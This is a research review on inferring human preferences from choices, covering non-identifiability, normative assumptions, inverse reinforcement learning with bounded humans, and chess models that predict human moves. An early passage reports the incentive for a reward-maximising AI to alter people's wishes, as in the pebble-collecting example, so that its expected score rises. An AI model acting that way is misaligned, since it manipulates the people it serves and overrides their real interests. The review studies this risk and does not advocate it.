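A capable AI might also examine the process inside a person that produces their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks the odds favor her, or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. Either explanation fits the call, though the two goals are opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from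 Bob's manner, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose.

Greater intelligence might help most with reading brains, which an AI could learn to do far better than people can. The AI would still have to work out what each part meant, because brain cells don't come with helpful names like the variables in a program. Suppose a scan of a diner found one process that drives them towards cake and another that keeps planning to give it up. The scan wouldn't show which process reflects what the diner wants and which one interferes with it.

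An AI that is good at changing people's wishes can also change the evidence about what they want. Suppose it can leave someone alone or alter them so that they eagerly collect pebbles. The altered person's behaviour would fit two accounts, either that the AI has overridden what they want or that they want pebbles in their new circumstances. Suppose also that the AI gives the second account a probability of only 1%. Leaving the person alone scores 5 points, the most the AI can achieve for their original wants. Altering them scores 4.98 if the first account is right, because collecting pebbles interferes slightly with those wants, and 10 if the second is right, because pebbles are so easy to supply. The expected score for altering them is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.98, or about 5.03, so an AI that maximises expected reward alters them. These numbers are only an illustration, but Armstrong and Mindermann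 expect this incentive to be common. They find it stronger when the person makes mistakes, since the AI then also gains by taking over and serving the original wants more efficiently.

### The assumptions people share

People work out what others want every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. Each one favours one combination of planner and reward function over another that predicts the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour can't confirm or refute it. In a follow-up essay, *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong adds that such assumptions are part of the definition of what a person wants, so they can't be a neutral way to discover it.

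Almost everyone agrees that anchoring, where people offer a price close to the last number they heard, is a mistake and not something they truly value. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong varies the case to find out why people agree. Suppose that instead of mentioning a number, the seller flatters or insults the buyer, and the buyer offers more or less as a result. Then suppose that the exchange is broadcast to the world. The price might change by the same amount each time, but Armstrong would call the change a bias after a random number, perfectly rational in front of the world, and somewhere in between after a private insult. On this view, judging people's rationality mostly means having a theory of what shouldn't matter to them.

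A reader of the essay makes a similar point about the *money pump*, a standard demonstration of irrationality. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and can keep swapping until they have no money left. Calling this a mistake assumes that people don't care about enjoying the swaps themselves. If they do, they are paying for entertainment, like anyone who buys the same pleasure repeatedly.

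Developers could build such assumptions in. Armstrong's example is the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If someone who receives a sword or a phone by chance would say they were happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone, the assumption implies that they prefer the sword. They could still be irrational, trying to hide that preference but so bad at getting what they want that they blurt out the truth. But simplicity becomes useful once the assumption is in place, because if they also repeatedly go to some trouble to get swords, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are fairly rational.

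The assumption is sometimes false. For example, people thank a beloved aunt for a present whether or not they like it. An AI needs to know when expressions of regret are sincere, and a rule with enough exceptions to cover that could become very long. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a short assumption can single out a very complicated reward function. This is encouraging for anyone trying to write one down, but nobody has yet found a short assumption that handles cases like the aunt's present.

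An AI that asks people what they want can't fully rely on their answers, because people lie and have biases about their own biases. Training it to spot lies from labelled examples doesn't avoid this, because the labels are also human statements. Armstrong suggests first teaching an AI to recognise the main human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, and only then letting it interpret their answers. He concedes that this teaching would also rely on human answers, but he thinks people are better at recognising shame or joy than at stating their values, which seems right for familiar situations.

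*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a more optimistic reply. People want many things as a means to other things they care about more, so an AI that knows some of a person's values can infer the rest. It could tell that someone who loves their family wouldn't want a worldwide catastrophe, even without evidence about catastrophes. This could help greatly with options that people have never faced. But it depends on people's wants fitting together sensibly as means and ends, and on the AI getting the first few values right. If the AI had those values reversed, the same reasoning would lead it to conclude that people would welcome the catastrophe.

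Sometimes there is no preference to infer, because the person can't rank the options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that an AI with enough data could still learn to reproduce the person's choices without knowing the reasons for them. The paper also argues that the role standards proposed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can be impossible to rank against one another too.

### Whether language models have acquired the assumptions

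Human writing is full of judgements about what people meant, regretted or did by mistake. A model trained on it could acquire people's normative assumptions without anyone listing them. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an observer who starts with no such assumptions. But the model would be learning a fact about what people *call* a mistake, and somebody would still have to decide that the AI should go by those judgements.

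Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, put a language model to work as a judge of human error. Some of the ratings that people give to an AI's answers reflect biases. One example is the story of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues had a model estimate the probability D that each rating came from a bias, and gave the rating a reliability of

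β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the threshold at which a rating starts to lose influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a rating that the model assigns a 10% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.98, and one assigned a 90% chance gets 0.02.

They tried this on two sets of questions, one with 205 items covering eight biases and another with about 30,000 items covering thirty. By default, the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. With the adjustment, the trained models chose the unbiased answer significantly more often and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

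So the judge had learned something useful about which judgements people regard as mistakes. But it was better at some biases than others, and for some it mistook the sound answer for the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by reversing the sign of its estimates for those biases, using twenty labelled examples of each. The labels supplied the normative assumption that the model lacked. Most of the questions also had an answer that experts agree on, as the Linda problem does, but there is no agreed answer to whether a person's loyalty to a failing family business is a bias or a value.

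In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, were less discerning. They told the models about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. This doesn't show that people prefer Tenits, because 12 coins are worth more than 11 of equal value. But the models inferred a preference anyway, and when they then chose between a lottery and a safe payment, they favoured payments in the currency that people had "preferred".

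Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models scientific reports on *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The reports explicitly called it a bias, but the models showed it anyway, and showed more of it when the report had found more of it in people. A model could know that something is a mistake and still make it, as people do, so this doesn't quite test whether the models could recognise the bias. It does suggest that labelling a behaviour as a bias in the text isn't enough to make a model treat it as an error. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so current systems may well do better on the coins. The harder test would be cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

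### Predicting choices in new situations

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A real AI sees only some situations, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine how much an observer can infer about the rest, though in their case people are predicting an AI. They make the task easier in other respects by assuming that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve, that the AI pursues it as well as its beliefs allow, and that those beliefs are correct about the effects of its actions in the setting where it learned.

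In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It learned in a population where 40% of patients have high blood pressure. All of these patients recover on treatment 1, and half recover on treatment 0. The treatments work equally well for the other patients. Now a second drug raises everyone's blood pressure. The data don't show whether treatment 1 is best for everyone now, because nobody has seen how patients with naturally lower blood pressure respond once a drug has raised it. The AI could hold different beliefs about these patients that all fit the data. On one set of beliefs, treatment 1 cures 80% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. On another, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. The AI would choose treatment 1 in the first case and treatment 0 in the second, even though its past behaviour is the same in both.

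The observer can still use data to narrow the range of advantages that the AI might expect from treatment 1. Without data, the expected advantage could be anything from −1 to 1, where 1 means that treatment 1 cures everyone and the alternative cures nobody. With the data, the range is −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind and show that watching the AI in more settings tightens the range. But if the observer knows only that something about certain variables will change, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

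The theorems are about AI agents, and applying them to people takes some care. People are harder to analyze in one respect, because an observer knows neither their goals nor how well they pursue them. Bellot and colleagues find that the range returns to −1 to 1 if the observer has no idea how the agent's real goal relates to its apparent one. People are easier to analyze in another respect, because they can describe how they'd feel about a change before it happens, though how much that helps depends on how well they can imagine the change.

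## Working back from the choices of a limited person

An AI can't tell wants from mistakes by observation alone, so its builders have to give it a model of how people err. With that model, it can work back from what someone did to what they probably wanted. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists do this and show that the two fields arrived at very similar formulas from separate starting points. The largest practical use they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and used the result to recommend routes that were 16–24% better.

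### The strength of a preference

The method is Bayes' rule:

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) · P(R)

Here a is what the person did and R is one candidate reward function. P(R) is how plausible R was beforehand, and P(a | R) is how likely someone with those wants would be to do a. The model of human error supplies P(a | R). The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | R) ∝ exp(β · R(a))

R(a) is the total reward that follows from a, and β is again the person's reliability.

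Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Under the formula, this logarithm equals β times the difference in utility between A and B. If β is 1, the difference is 1. If β is 5, the difference is only 0.2, because a reliable chooser who still picks B so often can't care much which one they get. Watching more choices gives a more exact value for the product but doesn't separate β from the difference in utility. The observer has to learn β some other way, for example from choices where it already knows the difference.

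Not knowing β often does no harm, since A comes out ahead either way. It matters when the AI has to weigh one preference against another. Someone might pick A over B 73% of the time when rested, with a β of 5, and C over D 73% of the time when exhausted, with a β of 1. They prefer C to D five times as strongly as they prefer A to B, but an AI that used the same β throughout would treat the two preferences as equally strong.

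It's also unclear whether the other 27% of choices are mistakes. Economists usually derive the same formula without assuming any mistakes. In their version, which Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option but knows things the observer doesn't, such as that they have a cold today. If these hidden factors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look random to the observer in exactly the way the Boltzmann formula describes. A low β then means that the observer is missing a lot of relevant information.

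An AI should act differently under these two readings. If the 27% are slips, it should serve A every time. If they reflect hidden reasons, always serving A fails the person whenever they have a reason to want B. A more capable AI could discover some of those reasons, such as the cold, and predict the choices better. The right β for that AI would be higher, although the person would be no more rational than before.

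### A driver who looks one step ahead

Random error is the easy case because it doesn't change which option the person picks most often, whereas short-sightedness can. Suppose a driver comes to a fork. Road L gives a reward of 2 now and later leads to an outcome worth x, while road R gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later. Here x is −10, so L is worth −8 in total and R is much better. But a driver who looks only one step ahead compares 2 with 1 and takes L whatever x is.

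An observer who assumes the driver has full foresight infers that the driver considers L at least as good as R. This means 2 + x is at least 1, so x is at least −1. The observer therefore concludes that the driver hardly minds an outcome the driver would in fact hate.

Allowing for random error doesn't fix this. A one-step driver with a β of 1 takes L 73% of the time, because the difference they can see is 1. An observer who allows for random error but not short-sightedness sets β times (2 + x − 1) equal to 1. This gives an x of 0 if the observer assumes a β of 1, and −0.8 if they assume a β of 5. As long as the driver takes L more than half the time, no value of β can bring the estimate of x below −1, and further trips only make the observer more confident in the estimate.

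An observer who knows that the driver looks one step ahead avoids the mistake but learns nothing about x from the choice of road. It needs other evidence, such as how the driver reacts on arrival.

The mistake is easier to make across a capability gap, because the more consequences an AI can foresee, the more it can wrongly believe people chose. An AI that couldn't foresee the outcome would have no reason to think the driver had accepted it.

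### Inferring beliefs and foresight along with wants

One remedy is to treat the person's limits as unknown too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer someone's wants, beliefs and biases together. It considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their impatience and their amount of random error. It then calculates how likely each would be to walk the observed route.

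The program models impatience with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward that comes after a delay d by 1 + kd, where k is the degree of impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so a month ahead they plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

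Evans and colleagues imagine Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up eating there. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to where she started. The program infers that either Alice's choices are very erratic, or she prefers the café and didn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be up close. Beth has similar tastes but expects the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Once the program allows for false beliefs, it also infers that Beth may have taken that route because she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

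In the most striking test, someone eats doughnuts on two days out of three and takes Beth's long way round to the café on the other. A program that ignores impatience infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The full program gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. These similar percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the margin of error on the 54% includes an even split, and the share of judges who chose an answer doesn't measure how confident each judge was. People's explanations are better evidence. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the program rated highest.

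These tests used human judgement as the standard of success, which is reasonable for choices about lunch but not for situations that human judges themselves misread. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority. The program also makes the normative assumption that a person's real preference is the one they would have without impatience, so it counts giving in to the doughnuts as an error.

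*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to people playing two simulated road games, and lets foresight change from moment to moment. In one game, 52 people steered a pedestrian across a road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The method learns one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, then learns which planners fit people best in each situation. When a vehicle was near, pedestrians' moves fitted shorter planning and drivers' moves fitted longer planning. On episodes held out for testing, the method predicted 65% of pedestrians' actions and 72% of drivers' actions, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method without the limit on foresight.

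This improvement doesn't show that the method learned more about what people want. Plain imitation, which doesn't infer wants, predicted even more of the actions (69% for pedestrians and 79% for drivers). The new method's reward functions were also similar to the standard method's, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. So modelling foresight mostly improved the description of how people plan. Perhaps the inferred wants changed so little because consequences in these games follow within seconds, whereas the driver at the fork doesn't consider the bad outcome at all.

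Another reason economists infer people's wants and beliefs instead of just copying their behaviour is that they need to predict choices nobody has faced yet. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little record of how Danes behave under lower taxes. Researchers inferred car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to predict the effect of other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut pollution. An AI that can offer people new options has to extrapolate in much the same way. But treating people's beliefs as unknown means that more reward functions fit their behaviour.

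### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

A person's mistakes can be useful evidence of their preferences if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they make. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who may or may not care about going fast. A driver with good foresight does the same thing in either case, so the observer can't tell whether they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass another car on the wrong side because it brings immediate progress, while one who doesn't care stays in lane, so the observer can tell which kind of driver they are watching.

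Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random environments with simulated people, each with one of 64 possible reward functions. They tried biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, each at several strengths. When the observer knew the bias exactly, every kind except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses made inference more accurate, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. Random error helped too. Perfect choices reveal only which option is better, but when people slip more often between close options, their errors also reveal how close the options are.

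The benefit depends on how accurately the observer models the person. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random error, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed random error.

This is encouraging because a capable AI may be able to learn people's biases in detail, and it doesn't need to make anyone more rational. But Chan and colleagues had to simulate their people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function to compare the inference with. Experimenters could ask people what they want, but they would already need to know which biases affected the answers.

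### How far a small error can spread

In practice, no model of human error will be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications. Researchers disagree about how much harm a small error in the model does.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result that supports reliable inference and one that counts against it. The unfavorable result is that, when actions can vary continuously, a person's real choice probabilities can be arbitrarily close to the ones the observer assumes and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. They prove this by constructing a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees, which seems unlikely to happen by chance.

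The good news needs an extra condition called *log-concavity*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better must never switch them to vanilla. If this condition holds, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the person's true reward function, and θ̃ for the observer's estimate of them. D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones in the situations the person meets, and c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. This limit on the error shrinks in proportion as the model of the person improves.

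But the limit can be so loose that it excludes almost nothing. Suppose the observer thinks the person values a reward one step later at 99% of the same reward now, when the person actually values it at 98%. With five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula Hong and colleagues derive for this kind of mistake guarantees only that D is below 500.

The errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments were much smaller. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how their controls worked or were still learning a task, and small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten real people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for expert pilots could be wrong about where they were trying to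 land. As the assumed model moved from an expert pilot towards the players' actual behaviour, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. But the observer had to infer only the pad's position, and human wants are far less simple.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow any reward function and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two rank all possible policies in the same order, at 0.5 they are roughly unrelated, and at 1 they rank the policies in opposite orders. Getting β wrong is harmless by this measure, because the order stays the same. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what the person thinks each action will lead to, the distance between the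 inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

This happens because the commuter's hidden bonus for reaching the town centre cancels out on leaving only if the observer has the discount rate right. Suppose the bonus is 1,000 points, and the observer discounts by 0.99 per step when the correct figure is 0.98. About 10 points are then left over for each arrival, so the observer thinks the commuter likes the town centre for its own sake. The commuter's behaviour doesn't limit how large the hidden bonus can be, so the leftover could outweigh everything else the commuter wants.

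Their result for small errors in the observed behaviour is even worse, because such errors can completely reverse the inferred order. In an extreme case, if someone picks A 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to make B look better. This hardly matters if the person barely cares about the choice, but it matters a great deal if they care very much and have a very low β, as someone might when choosing between two medical treatments they don't understand.

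Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier analysis because two reward functions can assign similar rewards and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best. But their own results describe the worst case, so a single strange pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest that excluding such pairs in advance might help, as long as this doesn't also exclude the true reward function.

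The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues start with one unknown number and find that small errors stay small, while Skalse and Abate put no restrictions on what people could want and find no such guarantee. The inference is therefore more robust when the observer already knows more about what people could want. An AI may know a lot about this for a route home or a meal, partly from human writing, but much less for a technology nobody has seen.

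### People who are still learning

All of these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but people get better at choosing as they learn what they like. Someone new to films may watch a few romances and westerns before finding out they love thrillers, and an observer who treats every choice alike will overestimate how much they like westerns.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer about two kinds of learner from their choices, without seeing the rewards they receive. A *no-regret* learner may learn in any way, provided that its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann* learner chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using its current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time.

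| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is best | Guaranteed | Conjectured, at a particular speed |
| How often the person would choose each action under the Boltzmann formula | No guarantee possible | Conjectured, at a particular speed |
| How much each action is worth to the person | No guarantee possible | Guaranteed |

If the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can find the best action by assuming it is the person's most recent one. The observer's total loss is then at most slightly more than the person's, so if the person's average loss shrinks to zero, the observer's does too.

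An AI may still be unable to infer how strong a preference is. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers from the first evening and never watches anything else. They may love thrillers and find everything else worthless, or they may like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. Both kinds of viewer meet the definition of a no-regret learner, and they behave identically forever. An AI can safely recommend another thriller to either. But it can't tell how disappointed they would be if there were no thrillers left, or how much they would pay to see one.

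A Boltzmann learner sometimes chooses the second-best option, so an observer can estimate how strongly the person prefers the best one. The observer counts how often the person picks each genre, subtracts the logarithms of the counts and divides by β. If the person watches thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and β is 1, the difference is again about 1. Early choices distort the count, but their share of it shrinks as the person makes more choices. If the person learns at a typical rate, the average error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices reduce it to about a tenth.

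This guarantee requires the observer to know β and the person to try every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that Boltzmann rationality doesn't really describe someone with limited abilities, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to estimate every reward correctly. The assumption that people eventually learn is probably the bigger obstacle when the capability gap is large. It suits films, because viewers know within two hours whether they liked one. Someone choosing a career gets few attempts, and a person may never learn about consequences that only a far more capable mind could trace back to their choice.

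### Combining people who each know a little

An observer may still be able to learn from people who never become good at a task, provided they're bad at it in different ways. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, specify for each person a limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. They then keep only the reward functions under which every person stays within their own limit. If the people vary enough, the remaining reward functions can identify the best behaviour even if nobody comes close to it.

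The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each simulated person knew about only one of them. The score for each inferred reward function was how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the optimum under that function, so 0 is perfect. The score fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method based on Boltzmann rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and nearly everyone walked past any given shortcut.

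They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

This suggests that an AI might bridge a capability gap by combining what many people each understand about a small part of a problem. But somebody has to set the limits. If they are too strict, the method discards the true reward function, and if they are too generous, it learns little. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them.

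The fork in the road shows how much the inference depends on variety among the drivers. If a driver who takes L falls short of the best choice by at most ε, then x is at least −1 − ε. The short-sighted driver actually falls short by 9, so setting ε to 9 allows the true value of −10, while setting it to 2 wrongly excludes it. Adding a thousand drivers with the same short sight and the same ε doesn't change this bound. Adding one driver who has seen where L leads, and who reliably takes R, shows that x is at most −1. If only the AI can foresee where L leads, no such driver exists.

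## Finding out whether stronger models predict people better

To infer what a person wants from their choices, an AI needs an accurate model of how they choose, including the mistakes they make. A capable AI might learn such a model from data, and researchers have tested this with two tasks. In *imitation*, the AI acts as the person, for example by taking a reading test as a ten-year-old would. In *prediction*, it predicts what the person will do, for example that a particular ten-year-old will get the fourth question wrong.

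When a model imitates someone less capable, it has to hold back what it knows, and it can fail through *competence leakage*, where its own knowledge shows through. It can use all of that knowledge when it predicts what the person will do. For example, it can work out the right answer to a problem, notice which step is difficult and judge that a child will go wrong there. A model that plays a child badly might therefore still predict children well, and preference inference needs prediction rather than imitation.

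### Chess players

Machines have played better chess than any human since about 2005, and websites hold records of human games at every skill level. Chess also simplifies the problem, because it's fairly safe to assume that both players want to win. A test of predictions then measures only how well a model captures the way players turn that goal into moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how often chess engines picked the move a human had played. They took 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands on the website Lichess. They left out openings, which players often memorise, and moves made with little time left, leaving about 500,000 positions per band.

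The usual way to make a chess engine play like a weaker person is to limit how far ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this with Stockfish, a leading engine, at 15 different depths. The versions that searched deeper were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones, so a weakened engine doesn't make the same mistakes as a weak person. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, predicted moves better than Stockfish did, but no version of it matched one level of player much better than another.

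They then trained networks like Leela's on human games instead, one for each rating band. These networks, called Maia, predicted human moves much better than either engine, and each did best on players near the rating it had trained on. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later compared all three with a single network that covers every rating. The table gives the share of human moves each predicted.

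| Model | Weakest group of players | Strongest group of players | Average of three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, shallowest search tested | 36.2% | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 36.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | 40.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 51.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
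| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 48.5% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 53.9% | 53.3% |

A deeper search improved Stockfish's predictions of the weakest players' chess moves by less than one percentage point, and a stronger version of Leela predicted them slightly less well than a weaker one. Training on human games improved accuracy by more than ten points. But the skill of the players in those games mattered, since the version of Maia trained on weak players' games predicted strong players' moves less well than Leela did.

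Capability in the sense of learning ability helped much more. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed to suit the geometry of the board, which was trained on human games to produce Maia-3. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves in a test where Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Accuracy also rose with size, from 55.4% at 5 million parameters to 56.6% at 23 million and 57.1% at 79 million. The same design added over 100 points to the rating of the chess engine Leela. A better learner thus became better at chess or at predicting people, depending on what it learned from. It's unclear how far accuracy can rise above 57%, because a person might play different moves in the same position on different days.

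These figures describe typical players at each rating, but an AI serving one person has to predict that person. According to a summary in *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on one player's games improves its predictions of that player by four or five percentage points. The retraining requires at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the unchanged Maia often predicts better. A newer method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. Few people have made even 20 choices of career or medical treatment, so an AI would have to rely heavily on other people's choices to predict theirs.

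*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the moves of 30 individual chess players. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model prompted to play the part of each player, matched 23% of their moves. Maia-2 matched 45%, and a language model trained for the study on many players and then on 1,000 records from the individual matched 51%. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than Maia-2 in general, but that didn't make up for its lack of training on human moves. The 23% may partly reflect how well GPT-5.4 plays chess, and role-play is only one way to use it. In the test by Monroe and colleagues, the much older GPT-3.5, which had access to the earlier moves of each game, predicted 53.7% of moves. The two tests used different positions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat one poor result as proof that a model can't predict human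 moves.

### Knowledge that a weak player doesn't use

A model can have a strong player's knowledge and still portray a weak player convincingly, as Maia-2 does. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

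Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a move. At the lowest ratings, the share of positions where Maia-2 found the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of this improvement remained even when they trained the new layer only on activity from the highest rating and applied it to the lower ones. The information needed for the better move was therefore largely present in Maia-2's internal activity even when it blundered.

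This is encouraging for preference inference because it means that extra knowledge doesn't by itself stop a model from reproducing a weaker mind's decisions. But Maia-2 learned which knowledge to leave unused from an enormous number of real human moves. A model without such a record, for instance of how people react to a technology that doesn't exist yet, would need another way to learn this.

### Strong partners for weak players

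A model of a weaker player is also useful for helping that player. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) sets up team chess games in which a strong engine and a weak player share control of the same pieces. In one version, a coin toss before every move decides who makes it, and the two can't consult each other. In another, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses the move. The weak player was always the Maia model trained on players rated about 1100, who are better than only about a fifth of Lichess players.

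Leela was a poor partner in these games. It tends to choose moves that are excellent if an excellent player follows them up, which its weak teammate often couldn't do. Hamade and colleagues built three engines that took the weak player into account, and all three beat teams led by Leela in both games. The best result was 66% of the available points, with a draw counting as half. In ordinary chess, though, none of the three came close to Leela, and the strongest took only 14% of the points. Being weaker than Leela doesn't by itself explain their success, because a team with Maia in both roles did worse than Leela's team.

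The engine that won 66% looked a short distance ahead using exact copies of the other players. Nobody has an exact copy of a human partner, so the experiment measures how much a correct model of a weak player helps, but doesn't show how to get one. The engine gained points both by leaving its teammate positions the teammate could handle and by setting problems its weak opponent was likely to get wrong, so an accurate model of someone's limits is as useful for exploiting them as for helping them.

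### Gamblers who are less rational than predicted

Language models learn mostly from what people write, which may give a misleading picture of what people do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with human choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The comparison used 9,831 pairs of gambles, with choices from at least 15 people for each pair. The 2024 models tested included GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.

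In the simplest sense, a rational gambler always takes the option with the higher *expected value*, the average payoff over many tries. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, so it predicted much more rational choices than people actually made.

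Even so, the larger models generally predicted the choices somewhat better. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.46 for the small Llama 3 and 0.62 for the large one. It was 0.61 for GPT-4o, which would have scored 0.48 by applying the expected-value rule to every problem. So when GPT-4o departed from the rule, it tended to do so in the same direction as people.

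Part of the mismatch arises because a model gave the same choice every time after reasoning, so its answers couldn't show a split such as 60% of people taking the first gamble. Liu and colleagues also asked for percentages, but the predictions were only slightly less rational. In an extra test, they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. These predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had done, which suggests that GPT-4o could predict less rational choices but didn't predict them for people.

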